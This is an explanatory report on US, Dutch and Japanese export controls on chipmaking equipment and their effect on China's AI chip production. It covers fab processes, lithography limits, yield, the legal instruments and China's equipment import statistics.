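# Export controls on chipmaking equipment and their effect on national AI hardware capacity

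## How AI chips are made and which machines matter

Export controls on chipmaking equipment are government restrictions on foreign sales of the machines that make computer chips. Since 2019, the United States, the Netherlands and Japan have restricted sales of the most advanced machines to China, partly to limit how many AI chips (processors built to train or run AI models) Chinese factories can produce. A country's AI hardware capacity can mean the computing power it makes, owns or uses, and equipment controls directly affect only what it makes. How much they reduce production depends on what each machine does and whether a factory can get the same result without it.

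A new chip factory, or fab, costs $10-20 billion, and equipment makes up 70-80% of that, according to *Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment Export Controls*, an explainer from the AI policy think tank IAPS. Five companies lead the equipment market: ASML of the Netherlands, Tokyo Electron of Japan, and the American firms Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of chokepoints in the AI supply chain, attributes 70% of the market to five firms. The research firm Yole Group put wafer-fab equipment revenue at $129 billion in 2025 and expected about $162 billion in 2026.

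### From bare wafer to packaged chip

Production starts with a wafer, a polished disc of very pure silicon, usually 300 mm across. The fab builds chips on it layer by layer. A modern chip can have up to 100 layers, according to ASML's *How microchips are made*, and the wafer goes through much the same sequence of machines for each one.

The loop starts with deposition, which coats the wafer with a thin film of conducting, insulating or semiconducting material. Another machine then spreads a light-sensitive coating called photoresist. A lithography machine projects light through a reticle, a plate that carries the pattern for that layer, and its optics shrink the image onto the resist (Li, 2023, *6 crucial steps in semiconductor manufacturing*). The light changes the resist chemically, so that baking and developing leave a stencil on the wafer. Etching tools remove the material the stencil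 leaves exposed, using reactive gases (dry etching) or chemical baths (wet etching). On some layers, the fab also fires ions into the silicon to adjust how it conducts, which is how it forms transistors, the chip's electrical switches. Cleaning tools strip off the remaining resist, and polishing tools flatten the surface if the next layer requires it.

Different companies dominate different parts of this loop. The table gives sellers' shares of world sales in 2024 where CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, has published them. These shares don't show where the buyers are.

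| Machine | Main suppliers | Leading countries, share of world sales |
|---|---|---|
| Lithography | ASML (Netherlands) | Netherlands 79%, Japan 17% |
| Deposition | Applied Materials, Lam Research (US); Tokyo Electron (Japan) | US 61%, Japan 15% |
| Dry etching | Lam Research, Applied Materials (US); Tokyo Electron (Japan) | US 59%, Japan 29% |
| Polishing | Applied Materials (US) | US 60% |
| Resist coating and developing | Tokyo Electron (Japan) | no figure by country |
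| Inspection and measurement | KLA (US) | no figure by country |

Within these broad categories, one or two companies supply nearly all of some types of tool. Emerging Technology Observatory's *Beyond TSMC and EUV* reports that Applied Materials and Lam Research together hold 91% of the market for one common type of deposition tool and 100% for another. Tokyo Electron had 91% of the market for machines that coat and develop resist in 2025, according to the equity research firm Envalith. The Shashi's *Semiconductor Equipment* lists smaller Japanese firms with niches, including SCREEN in cleaning equipment and Lasertec, the only supplier of one kind of inspection system for the most advanced reticles.

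A fab cannot work without inspection, even though inspection adds nothing to the wafer. KLA's *Chip Manufacturing 101* reports more than a thousand process steps per chip and defects that are often smaller than 10 nanometres (a nanometre, nm, is a millionth of a millimetre). KLA sells inspection machines and has reason to stress their value, but arithmetic supports the point. If each of a thousand steps left 99.9% of the chips intact, only about 37% would survive them all. Fabs therefore check wafers throughout the process, early enough to correct the machine at fault.

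Once the last layer is finished, the fab tests the wafer electrically, and a saw cuts it into separate chips, or dies. Packaging then mounts each die on a base that connects it to the rest of a computer, and a final test follows. The whole sequence takes months. *Between Spark and Silicon* (2026) cites 2021 industry figures that put work on the wafer at about 12 weeks on average, and 14 to 20 weeks for advanced processes. ASML's *Strategic report* for 2025 gives a figure of up to six months from wafer to finished chips. A machine that starts work in January may therefore not add to the supply of chips until the summer.

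### Node and yield

Chipmakers name each generation of manufacturing, or node, in nanometres, such as 7 nm, 5 nm or 3 nm. A smaller number means smaller transistors packed closer together, but the number no longer measures any particular part of the chip. ASML's standard machines for the finest printing have a resolution of 13 nm, and ASML lists them for the 7, 5 and 3 nm nodes.

Higher transistor density gives a fab more computing power from each wafer. If a new node fits twice as many transistors into a square millimetre, a wafer carries about twice as many arithmetic circuits. The finer process takes more steps, which adds cost, but the gain has usually been well worth it.

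Density also raises computing power per watt. Switching a transistor means charging or discharging a very small capacitor, which takes energy roughly equal to the capacitance times the square of the voltage. Smaller transistors and shorter wires have less capacitance and can often run at a lower voltage. A 10% cut in voltage alone saves 19% of the energy. These savings matter a great deal for AI because a data centre has limited electricity and a chip can shed only so much heat. A country without the newest node can still build large AI systems from older chips, but it needs more wafers and more electricity for the same work.

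Yield, the share of chips on a wafer that work, counts for as much as density. A common way to estimate it is Murphy's model:

Y = [(1 − e^(−AD)) / (AD)]²

Here A is the area of the die and D is the number of defects per unit of area. *Embodied Emissions of 2.5D and 3D Scaling in Chipletized GPUs* (2026), a study of the carbon emissions from making AI processors, uses this model with 0.1 defects per square centimetre. At that rate, if a defect anywhere on the die is fatal, a die of 1 cm² has a yield of 91%. The largest AI processors have dies of about 8 cm², which lowers the yield to 47%. Roughly 65 of these dies fit on a 300 mm wafer, so about 31 would work. With three times as many defects, the yield drops to 14% and the wafer produces nine working dies, even though the fab has used the same machines for the same number of hours.

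Actual losses are usually smaller than this because designers include spare circuits and companies sell processors with the faulty parts switched off. This raises output but makes yield ambiguous, since two analysts can calculate different yields for the same wafer depending on how much damage they accept in a working chip.

### EUV, immersion DUV and printing in several passes

Lithography sets the limit on how fine a pattern the other machines have to work with. A formula called the Rayleigh criterion gives the smallest feature that a machine can print in one exposure:

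CD = k₁ × λ / NA

CD, the critical dimension, is the size of the feature, and λ is the wavelength of the light. NA, the numerical aperture, measures how much light the optics collect. The factor k₁ covers everything else in the process, and ASML gives its physical lower limit as 0.25. Printing smaller features therefore requires a shorter wavelength, a higher NA or a k₁ closer to 0.25.

The most advanced deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines use light with a wavelength of 193 nm. In air, their numerical aperture cannot exceed 1. Immersion DUV machines project the light through a layer of water between the lens and the wafer, which raises the numerical aperture to 1.35, according to ASML. The formula then gives a resolution limit of about 36 nm. ASML rates one of its current immersion machines, the NXT:1980Fi, at 38 nm, so better optics or processes can improve the resolution of a single exposure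 by almost nothing.

Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography uses light with a wavelength of 13.5 nm. Even with a numerical aperture of only 0.33, the theoretical minimum feature size is about 10 nm, and the machines achieve 13 nm in practice. The newest models, with an aperture of 0.55, reach 8 nm. Most materials, including lenses, absorb EUV light, so the machine has to steer it with extremely smooth mirrors inside a vacuum. ASML spent more than €6 billion over 17 years on the technology and remains its only supplier. *In the Chip War, Export Bans Have Worked* (Fedasiuk and Torres, 2026) puts the price of a machine at $250 million, and IAPS puts the latest models at nearly $400 million. ASML sold 48 EUV systems and 279 DUV systems of all kinds in 2025, according to its *Financial performance* report. Fabs that own EUV machines use them for the most intricate layers and print the rest with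 DUV, so immersion DUV machines are standard equipment in leading-edge fabs too.

A fab without EUV can still get below 38 nm by forming a pattern in several steps. One method splits a dense pattern between two reticles, then prints and etches each half in turn, with the second set of lines in the gaps of the first. Another needs only one exposure to make the lines. The fab prints a set of lines, coats their sides with a thin film and etches away the original lines, which leaves two thin walls where each line stood. Repeating the process leaves four. An immersion machine prints lines 38 nm wide with gaps of the same width, so the pattern repeats every 76 nm. Quadrupling reduces that distance to 19 nm, the same limit chentfred gives for such a machine in *SMIC's SAQP + LELE Patterning Approach*. SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, aims for 24 nm in the patent applications discussed there.

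Immersion lithography needs double patterning at the 16 and 14 nm nodes and quadruple patterning at 7 nm, according to the trade publication Semiconductor Engineering. The leading fabs made their first 7 nm chips this way, before EUV was ready for mass production.

Patterning without EUV takes longer and usually lowers yield. The line-multiplying method produces only long parallel lines, which the fab must then cut into useful shapes with further exposures. In 2017 imec, a Belgian research centre, said that one demanding set of wiring layers would need either quadruple patterning plus three separate masks for the cuts, or a single EUV exposure. ASML's immersion machine handles 330 wafers an hour, but a layer that takes three exposures reduces that to 110, half the rate of the company's current EUV model. Each exposure also has to line up with the earlier ones to within a few nanometres, and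 a misplaced edge can ruin the chip. The line-multiplying method also shifts much of the work to deposition and etching tools. Applied Materials' *Advanced Patterning* describes a significant rise in deposition and etching steps, so a fab that replaces EUV in this way will need more of those machines to make the same number of wafers.

It is unclear whether multiple patterning with DUV costs more than using EUV. ASML, which sells both kinds of machine, presents EUV as cheaper than complex multiple patterning. An analysis on the industry site SemiWiki finds that two DUV passes cost much less than one EUV exposure and use half the energy, and that even four passes use slightly less energy. Which method costs less probably depends on how many passes a layer needs. The SemiWiki analysis acknowledges that the DUV route takes extra steps. For a fab that is short of machines, those steps may matter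 more than the cost, because they reduce the number of wafers it can finish in a month.

### Why an AI chip needs two kinds of fab

An AI chip, as sold, is a package of several dies. The logic die does the arithmetic but has far too little memory to hold a large AI model, so data must stream in from outside, and the arithmetic circuits sit idle when the data arrive late. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) addresses this by stacking memory dies and placing the stack right beside the logic die. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) ranks memory capacity, yield and packaging as equal in importance to the logic die.

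This memory is DRAM, which stores each bit as a charge in a tiny capacitor. A DRAM fab makes vast numbers of identical capacitors, while a logic fab makes fast transistors in irregular patterns. Both buy machines from the same companies, but they run different processes and mostly belong to different firms. Taiwan's TSMC makes around 90 percent of the most advanced logic chips, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a proposal that examines whether inspectors could monitor the supply chain. Three companies, South Korea's SK Hynix and Samsung and the US firm Micron, share the market for high-bandwidth memory (HBM). The US controls also distinguish memory from logic, and the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025) lists HBM and DRAM among the items they cover.

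Packaging joins the two products and adds further losses. The study of embodied emissions assumes that each die has a 99% chance of being attached successfully. At that rate, about one in ten packages with ten dies would fail, and each failure can waste dies that had already passed their tests.

### From machines to computing power

A fab's machines and the number of steps in its process determine how many wafers it can finish. The later links in the chain are a matter of multiplication:

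- working logic dies = wafers × dies per wafer × yield
- finished AI chips = the number that the logic dies or the HBM stacks allow, whichever is smaller, × packaging yield
- computing power = finished AI chips × operations per second of each chip

Suppose a fab completes 1,000 wafers of large logic dies at the 47% yield worked out above, producing about 31,000 good dies. If each chip needs one die and five HBM stacks, and the country can obtain only 100,000 stacks, it can assemble at most 20,000 chips, or about 18,800 after packaging losses. More than a third of the good logic dies go unused. Adding lithography machines to the logic fab would not increase AI chip output until the supply of memory grew.

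Data on export controls cover different links in this chain. Customs offices record machines and chips crossing the border, and toolmakers' accounts record sales. Some analysts estimate wafers and yields at particular fabs, while others estimate the number of finished AI chips or total computing power. A change at one link may not affect the next, because a company may keep imported machines in storage or use them to make chips for cars. Figures for the computing power a country owns also include AI chips that it imported rather than made.

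## What the export controls restrict and what they are meant to achieve

Most controls on chipmaking equipment work through licences. A government lists certain machines, buyers or uses, and a company needs a licence to make a listed sale. Officials may weigh each application on its merits, or they may start from a "presumption of denial", which means they expect to refuse it. The effect of a control therefore depends on how officials decide applications as well as on the wording of the list. In the United States, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, decides these applications.

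### The legal instruments

Under a countrywide control, BIS adds a type of machine to its control list with technical specifications, and every sale of that machine to China then needs a licence, whoever the buyer is. This works well for machines that only an advanced fab would want, but poorly for many etching, deposition and inspection tools, because fabs use the same models for old and new chips. According to *Understanding the Biden Administration's Updated Export Controls*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, the US rules deal with this by applying countrywide controls to tools that are useful only for advanced chips, and restricting a much larger group of general-purpose tools only for particular uses and buyers.

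The restriction on uses depends on what the buyer's fab makes. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) set a threshold for each of three kinds of chip:

| Chip | The control covers fabs in China that make |
|---|---|
| Logic | chips at the 16 or 14 nm node or below, or with non-planar transistors |
| DRAM | chips with a half-pitch of 18 nm or less |
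| NAND flash | chips with 128 or more layers |

Non-planar transistors rise above the silicon surface as fins or sheets instead of lying flat. Half-pitch is half the distance at which a pattern of lines repeats. NAND flash is the memory that phones and laptops use for storage, and manufacturers build it in stacked layers.

A seller that knows, or has reason to know, that a fab makes such chips needs a licence for any item under US jurisdiction, including ordinary spare parts. If the seller can't tell what the fab makes, it still needs a licence for listed chipmaking equipment, materials, software and technology. As written, this is the strictest part of the US rules, but it relies on buyers telling the truth. Industry sources told CSIS that SMIC, Huawei (the Chinese telecoms company that designs the Ascend AI chips) and the memory maker YMTC had obtained US equipment through shell companies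 and partner firms that deceived exporters.

The Entity List applies to named buyers. Exporters need a licence to supply a listed organisation with the items set out in its entry, which also states how strictly officials will review applications. A committee of officials from the Commerce, State, Defense and Energy departments, and sometimes the Treasury, can add an organisation by majority vote if it has specific grounds to think the organisation threatens US security or foreign policy interests, but it must vote unanimously to remove one.

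The list applies only to the companies named on it. According to the Congressional Research Service, Huawei sold its Honor business to a Chinese government consortium in 2020, and the new company could resume partnerships with US firms because BIS did not list it. CXMT, the company leading China's effort to make HBM, was still not on the list in September 2025 and could buy US equipment.

The foreign direct product rule covers goods made abroad. US export law ordinarily applies to American goods and to foreign goods in which US content exceeds a set share of the value, usually 25%. This rule extends it to foreign goods that a factory made with US technology, software or tools, even if they contain no American parts. In 2020 the first Trump administration used it to stop TSMC from making chips that Huawei had designed, because TSMC's factories depend on US machines. The Bureau of Industry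 and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) applied the same reasoning to chipmaking machines themselves. A company that sells such a machine from outside the United States now has to answer four questions:

1. Does the machine fall under one of the listed types?
2. Did US technology or tools contribute to making the machine, or any chip inside it?
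3. Is it going to China or another restricted country, or to a company that BIS has marked on the Entity List for this purpose?
4. Is the seller shipping from a country that the rule exempts?

BIS presumes that every chip was made using at least one US tool, so a machine containing even one chip raises a warning that the seller must resolve before shipping. CSIS concludes that the rule could conceivably cover all chipmaking equipment made anywhere in the world.

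The US rule on foreign-made chipmaking equipment exempts exports from 33 countries, including Japan and most of the European Union, but not South Korea, Taiwan, Singapore or Malaysia. A Japanese company that ships a listed etching machine from Japan is subject to Japanese law, but it needs a US licence to ship the same machine from a factory in Malaysia. According to CSIS, American toolmakers had expanded production abroad partly to keep supplying China, and the rule closes that route. US officials rely on American and allied firms to comply, since those firms face serious legal and financial risks if they break the rules. They do not expect compliance from Chinese companies inside China.

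The controls also restrict the work of "US persons", a term that includes American citizens and permanent residents, companies organised under US law and their foreign branches, and anyone physically in the United States. Under the 2022 rule, they need a licence to ship an item to a fab above the thresholds, to help someone else ship it, or to service it, even when the item falls outside US jurisdiction. An American engineer employed by a Chinese company could therefore need a licence to repair a machine with no US parts. A fab has to keep its machines precisely adjusted, so losing service engineers can hurt it even if it loses no machines.

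### From the EUV refusal to the rules of 2026

The Dutch government restricted EUV exports to China under American pressure. ASML's licence to send an EUV machine to China expired on 30 June 2019, and the government did not renew it within the usual eight-week review period, according to eeNews Europe's *US lobbied hard to deny China EUV lithography*. The United States had to rely on persuasion because US parts made up less than 25% of the machine. Reuters' *Trump administration pressed Dutch hard to cancel China chip-equipment sale* describes lobbying by Secretary of State Mike Pompeo and a classified intelligence report that White House officials shared with the Dutch prime minister.

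Accounts differ on when the Dutch decided. eeNews Europe dates the handover of the intelligence report to July, after the licence had expired. According to *Why ASML is the EU's most Important Bargaining Chip*, from the Institute for European Policymaking at Bocconi University, US officials had convinced the prime minister before the licence expired. ASML had not exported any EUV machines to China by then, so the refusal kept the technology out from the start.

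In December 2020 BIS, part of the U.S. Department of Commerce, put SMIC on the Entity List. The department cited China's policy of "military-civil fusion", which aims to remove barriers between civilian and military industry, and evidence of SMIC's dealings with military companies. It set a presumption of denial for items "uniquely required" to make chips at 10 nm or below. Officials would judge applications for nodes above 10 nm case by case. Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Adds 77 Entities to Entity List, Including China's SMIC* (2020) reports on a briefing in which one official called the measure a "forward-looking technology redline" and said that SMIC would need a US tool to reach production at 10 nm.

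The words "uniquely required" narrowed the restriction considerably. A deposition tool that works at both 28 nm and 7 nm is not uniquely required for either, so SMIC could still hope to buy many of the machines needed for a finer process.

The rule of 7 October 2022 applied to all of China. It created the thresholds in the table, the limits on US persons and a control on certain machines. Kendler (2022), in *Written Presentation of Assistant Secretary Thea D. Rozman Kendler*, said only the United States produced these machines. The rule also restricted parts and materials for Chinese companies that develop their own chipmaking equipment. BIS put the equipment controls into force on the day it released them, citing urgency, and invited comments afterwards.

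Applications to supply Chinese-owned fabs above the thresholds faced a presumption of denial, while those for fabs in China with U.S. or allied owners got case-by-case review. BIS expected about 50 more applications a year for the listed machines and 25 for the control on uses, compared with 1,600 for advanced chips and computers. Few companies will apply when they expect to be refused, so a count of rejected applications would understate the sales that the rule prevented.

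Controls on tools that only American firms made did not cover Dutch and Japanese machines, which were left to their own governments to regulate. Japan began requiring licences for 23 types of chipmaking equipment in July 2023. The Dutch rule took effect on 1 September, after a letter to parliament in March. The Dutch trade minister, Liesje Schreinemacher, gave national security as the reason in the Government of the Netherlands' *Government publishes additional export measures for advanced semiconductor manufacturing equipment* (2023). The rule, which CSIS's *Updated Dutch Export Controls* gives in English, defines the machines by the technology they use or by a performance threshold. It requires a licence but does not ban sales outright.

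In January 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security extended its 2022 controls to Macau. That October, its *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023) added more types of machine to the countrywide list. It also extended the licence requirement to about two dozen countries, including Russia and Iran, which made it harder to route a machine through one of them. The new rules created some exceptions for fabs in China without Chinese majority owners. They replaced the earlier rules on 17 November, according to Kelley Drye's *Commerce Department Strengthens Semiconductor and Advanced Computing Controls*.

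The December 2024 package was broader. BIS introduced the two new foreign direct product rules, one for the most advanced machines and one for marked companies, and added 140 organisations to the Entity List. According to the Congressional Research Service, BIS also tightened equipment restrictions on 16 Chinese entities. It added several machines to the control list to make it harder to print fine patterns in several passes with immersion DUV, the method SMIC had used to reach 7 nm. Other additions covered tools for drilling the vertical connections through stacked memory dies.

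The package of controls also restricted high-bandwidth memory (HBM) itself for the first time. CSIS puts the effective limit at 3.3 gigabytes per second per square millimetre of the memory package. That limit blocks anything newer than HBM2, which dates from 2016 and remains available under certain conditions.

The US countrywide control did not cover every immersion machine. Government sources told CSIS that it began at the performance of ASML's NXT:2000i. The Netherlands had started to require licences for two older models, the 1970i and 1980i, in September 2024, so their sale depended on Dutch decisions. The US rule also did not restrict machines that fabs had already imported. A fab could move a machine from a warehouse to the production line it was bought for without a licence, because the move did not count as a new transfer.

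BIS had set narrow thresholds to avoid restricting ordinary trade, and acknowledged in the 2024 rule that this made them more complex. Narrow thresholds also give companies an incentive to design around them. CXMT reportedly recalculated the features of its memory chips so that they fell outside the 2022 limits, and the December 2024 package changed the definition of advanced DRAM.

The main equipment measures of 2025 concerned intermediaries and foreign-owned fabs. In September BIS added 23 Chinese organisations to the Entity List, including some that it accused of supplying controlled equipment to SMIC. That month it also announced the end of a standing authorisation for the Chinese fabs of Samsung and SK Hynix. Both companies had been "validated end users", a status that lets exporters ship approved items to a pre-approved factory without applying for a licence each time. The authorisation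 ended on 31 December 2025.

By then the US government had approved shipments of selected tools to the two companies' Chinese fabs for 2026, as Semicon Leaders Asia's *U.S. Approves Limited Chip Equipment Exports to China for 2026* (2025) reported. The machines keep arriving, but permission now lasts only a year at a time, while chipmakers plan their factories years ahead. These fabs also complicate the trade figures. A machine shipped to SK Hynix in China counts as a Chinese import, just like one shipped to SMIC, but it adds nothing to the capacity of Chinese-owned chipmakers.

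During 2026 Congress debated the MATCH Act, a bill to tighten equipment controls. In November BIS issued a rule on remote access to advanced chips. The rule concerns the computing power that Chinese companies use, not what China's fabs can make.

### How large a lead

For decades, US policy accepted that China would advance, as long as it stayed behind the United States. Sullivan (2022), in *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan*, described this as a "sliding scale" approach, in which the United States needed to stay only a couple of generations ahead. He rejected that approach three weeks before the October rule, arguing that for basic technologies such as advanced logic and memory chips, "we must maintain as large of ...". Kendler later told companies that this was the aim of the October measures.

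The thresholds reflect the change. When the Commerce Department set the threshold for SMIC at 10 nm in 2020, the leading fabs were making 5 nm chips, two generations ahead. By 2022 those fabs were moving to 3 nm, so a sliding scale would have moved the threshold to a finer node. BIS instead moved it back to 16 and 14 nm and applied it to every Chinese-owned fab. A fixed threshold also becomes stricter over time, because the gap between it and the best available technology grows with each new node.

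The two policies call for different measures of success. If the aim is to stay two generations ahead, success can be measured by comparing the best Chinese process with the best one elsewhere. Seeking the largest possible lead sets no target gap, so the measure is whether the gap is wider than it would have been without the controls, which nobody can observe directly.

### The aims as claims that evidence could test

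Official texts show what a government is willing to defend in public, but they are weaker evidence of its full motives. US law requires BIS to justify controls on national security or foreign policy grounds, so its rules focus more on weapons and surveillance than on commerce. Even so, the American and Dutch statements include several aims specific enough to test.

Keeping EUV out of China is the easiest aim to check, because the machines are few, very large and made by one supplier. The aim fails if a Chinese fab produces chips with EUV, whether the machine is imported or made in China. Success would be only weak evidence that the other aims were met, because fabs can reach 7 nm with immersion DUV.

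The goal of holding Chinese fabs at older nodes is harder to define. If the 16/14 nm threshold is a ceiling, SMIC has already passed it by making 7 nm chips. The legal texts set more modest aims. The 2022 rule seeks to "limit" China's ability to obtain manufacturing capabilities, and the 2024 rule to "impair" the production of advanced chips. On that reading, the controls could count as successful even if China makes 7 nm chips, provided those chips came later, cost more or had a lower yield than they otherwise would have. This standard is reasonable but lenient, since some delay or extra cost can nearly always be found, so it is more useful to ask how large the delay and extra cost are.

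One aim of the equipment controls is to limit the number of AI chips China can make, which supports the separate controls on the chips themselves. BIS reasoned that refusing to sell China advanced processors would achieve little if China could make its own, so equipment controls had to accompany chip controls. The relevant measure for this aim is the number of finished AI chips and their combined computing power, because a fab can pass a node threshold and still make few AI chips if its yield is poor or HBM is scarce.

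The rules devote the most space to the military aim, which is also the hardest to test, partly because armed forces do not publish which chips they use. BIS lists nuclear weapons design, missiles, electronic warfare, autonomous weapons and mass surveillance among the uses that concern it. If domestic supply is small, the armed forces could also get chips before commercial buyers, so a fall in China's total output might hurt its commercial AI companies and barely affect its weapons programmes. The military case for the controls is stronger for uses that need computing on a very large scale, such as the large AI models that the 2024 rule singles out.

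The aim of keeping allied suppliers ahead is most explicit in the Dutch controls. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Announced export controls on semiconductor manufacturing equipment*, the Dutch government gave three aims in March 2023: preventing undesirable uses such as weapons, avoiding long-term strategic dependence, and maintaining Dutch technological leadership. The US restriction on parts for Chinese toolmakers serves a similar purpose. CSIS also sees an effort to protect American companies' revenue by still allowing sales of less advanced technology.

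This aim conflicts with the others. Sales to China by companies such as ASML and Applied Materials fund research at home but also add to Chinese capacity. Blocking those sales gives Chinese toolmakers customers they might not otherwise have won. Market shares and company accounts can show which effect is larger.

Economists have modelled when such restrictions benefit the country that imposes them. Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger (2024), in *A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation*, consider a dominant country that wins concessions by threatening to withhold trade. Its power depends on other countries lacking good substitutes for what it supplies, and shrinks as they build alternatives. Liu, Rotemberg and Traiberman (2024), in *Sabotage as Industrial Policy*, treat controls as a way to destroy a rival's productivity in a particular good. The country imposing them can gain if production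 moves to its own factories and its export prices rise relative to its import prices. For semiconductors, they find that a partial loss of foreign productivity would lower US real income, but a comprehensive loss would raise it.

Both results depend on assumptions that need evidence. If Chinese toolmakers can replace the missing machines within a few years, the threat loses its force. If the controls raise Chinese costs without removing much capacity, the United States could be in the partial case, where it loses income. Either possibility would undercut the claim that the controls pay for themselves, but neither would make them a mistake on security grounds, because a government may accept an economic loss in return for a military advantage.

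Bargaining like that in the first model has happened in practice. In May 2025 BIS required licences for sales of chip design software to China, and in July it dropped the requirement after China agreed to resume licensing exports of rare earth magnets to US firms. The Congressional Research Service also cites reports that BIS held back other controls during that year's tariff talks. A government has reason to trade its controls away if it wants leverage, but not if it wants the largest possible lead. If the goal is leverage, a relaxed rule is a sign that the threat worked.

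### China's objection

China's government rejects the security argument. After the SMIC listing in 2020, a foreign ministry spokesperson said the restrictions would harm both Chinese and American companies, and urged Washington to stop its "oppression of foreign companies". On 17 November 2026, the ministry also objected to the rule on remote access. Its spokesperson, Guo Jiakun, accused the United States of stretching the concept of national security, suppressing China's high-tech industries and disrupting global supply chains, and called the restrictions "typical economic coercion" and "long-arm jurisdiction", according to *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026), a report from China's state news agency, Xinhua.

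"Long-arm jurisdiction" means applying a country's laws outside its borders, and the term fairly describes the foreign direct product rule. CSIS calls the 2024 version a remarkable expansion. China's complaint about national security is harder to settle. BIS argues that it has to control whole classes of technology because military-civil fusion makes it difficult to tell which goods will end up in military hands. China can reply that this reasoning would cover almost any advanced industry. Sullivan's call for the largest possible lead and the Dutch interest in technological leadership give that reply some support.

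China responded to the December 2024 package by banning exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States and restricting graphite (Holland & Knight, 2024). Chipmakers and other manufacturers use these materials, so part of the burden of the equipment controls falls on American buyers who do no business in China.

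## What customs statistics on machines and chips show

Every machine that legally crosses a border comes with a customs declaration giving its value, its quantity and a code for the type of good. Most countries publish the totals monthly, so analysts usually turn to customs statistics first when they ask how much equipment China is still buying. The statistics measure purchases fairly well, but it is harder to tell from them how much AI hardware capacity those purchases add, partly because the codes are older than the controls and were not designed to distinguish machines for advanced fabs from machines for ordinary ones.

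### The codes for machines and chips

The Harmonized System (HS) is a list of goods that nearly all trading countries share. The first four digits of an HS code give the heading and the next two give the subheading. Each country adds its own digits after those six. The headings that matter most here are 8486, for chipmaking equipment, and 8542, for integrated circuits.

| Code | Goods |
|---|---|
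| 8486.10 | Machines for making silicon crystals and wafers |
| 8486.20 | Machines for making semiconductor devices and integrated circuits |
| 8486.30 | Machines for making flat-panel displays |
| 8486.40 | Machines for making reticles, assembling chips and handling wafers |
| 8486.90 | Parts for all of the above |
| 8542.31 | Processors and controllers |
| 8542.32 | Memory chips |
| 8542.33 | Amplifiers |
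| 8542.39 | Other integrated circuits |

Lithography, etching and deposition machines all fall under the six-digit customs code 8486.20, but China's eight-digit codes separate them. Lithography has two codes, 8486.20.31 for "step and repeat aligners" and 8486.20.39 for other machines that project or draw circuit patterns. Machines for chemical vapour deposition, which grows a film from reactive gases, fall under 8486.20.21, and those for dry plasma etching fall under 8486.20.41.

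The most detailed public study at this level is *China Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment Import Analysis* (David and Stewart, 2024), written for Silverado Policy Accelerator, a Washington think tank. In 2023 the Netherlands was China's largest source of lithography equipment, with Japan second. Singapore led in chemical vapour deposition, Japan and Malaysia in dry etching, and the United States in parts. The sales shares in the first section differ because they count equipment by the seller's nationality, while customs offices record where it comes from. In those shares, American companies dominate deposition and etching, and no company from Singapore or Malaysia appears.

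### China's equipment imports by year

China imported about $9 billion of chipmaking equipment in 2014 and $13.8 billion in 2017. The next table shows imports since 2020. The figures up to 2023 come from David and Stewart, and the 2025 figure comes from a later analysis by Silverado Policy Accelerator (2026), which put growth that year at 4%. The 2024 figure is calculated from the 2025 figure and that growth rate.

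| Year | Imports, $ billion | Change on the year before |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 26.9 | |
| 2021 | 38.6 | +43% |
| 2022 | 35.0 | −9% |
| 2023 | 42.5 | +21% |
| 2024 | about 49 | +16% |
| 2025 | 51.1 | +4% |

All of the growth in 2023 came in the second half. Imports in the first half were lower than in the same months of 2022, then rose sharply, especially from the Netherlands. Lithography equipment contributed more to the year's growth than any other type. Japan's licence requirement took effect that July and the Dutch one in September, so the timing fits a rush to buy before the rules tightened. The timing also fits the explanation in David and Stewart's subtitle, that Chinese companies were building many fabs for chips at 28 nm and larger. Most equipment for those fabs remained freely available. Both would have raised imports in the same months, so the totals don't show how much each contributed.

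China's imports of chipmaking equipment were 46% higher in 2025 than in 2022, the year of the October rule. This is strong evidence that the controls did not cut China off from foreign equipment in general. But it is weak evidence about the advanced equipment the controls cover, and it doesn't show how much China would have bought without them. The studies in the next section try to estimate that.

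The mix of countries supplying China's chipmaking equipment has changed more than its total equipment imports. The American share of these imports fell from 23% in 2016 to 9% in 2025, according to Silverado. Japan and the Netherlands were the largest sources in 2025, and imports from countries outside the top five grew by 28%. In March 2026, TechInsights' *Equipment Import Growth Slows but Concentrates in Major Fab Locations* reported that imports were still growing, though more slowly, and were increasingly going to Shanghai, Guangdong and Beijing.

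A fall in imports from one country may have nothing to do with controls. TrendForce's *China's 1H25 Chip Equipment Imports From Japan Dip 2.9%* (2025) cites Chinese customs data showing that China imported $6.4 billion of chip equipment from Japan in the first half of 2025, slightly less than a year earlier. Tighter licensing could explain a dip of that size, but so could the AI boom. Japanese toolmakers put TSMC, Samsung and SK Hynix ahead of Chinese buyers in 2025 because the boom had filled their order books, according to a trade report cited in Caixin Global's *Japan's Chip Exports to China Surge as Bilateral Trade Rebounds* (2026).

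Published totals also differ because analysts choose different codes. TrendForce gives $47.1 billion for China's imports in 2024, about $2 billion less than the Silverado series implies. The gap is much wider for American equipment. Silverado's 9% share implies about $4.6 billion in 2025, whereas Nikkei Asia's *China snaps up US chip tools via Southeast Asia* puts direct imports from the United States at about $2 billion, also using Chinese customs records. Silverado's totals include some measuring instruments as well as parts, of which the United States was the largest supplier in 2023. Nikkei Asia's use of a narrower set of codes probably explains most of the difference. The United States was still China's fourth-largest source in 2025 in Silverado's data, but had fallen behind Malaysia in Nikkei Asia's.

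A fab's output depends on its total stock of machines, while yearly imports measure only additions to that stock. The Silverado figures add up to about $330 billion of imports from 2014 to 2025, around two-thirds of it from 2021 onwards. If all imports had stopped at the end of 2025, Chinese fabs would still have had several years' worth of fairly new machines, though they would have needed parts and servicing to keep them running.

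### Measures of a country's position

Analysts turn these totals into a few standard measures. The trade balance is a country's exports of a good minus its imports. Revealed comparative advantage (RCA) compares the good's weight in a country's exports with its weight in world exports:

RCA = (country's exports of the good / country's total exports) ÷ (world exports of the good / world total exports)

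A value above 1 means that the good makes up a larger share of the country's exports than of world exports. An easier way to calculate the same number is to divide the country's share of world exports of the good by its share of total world exports.

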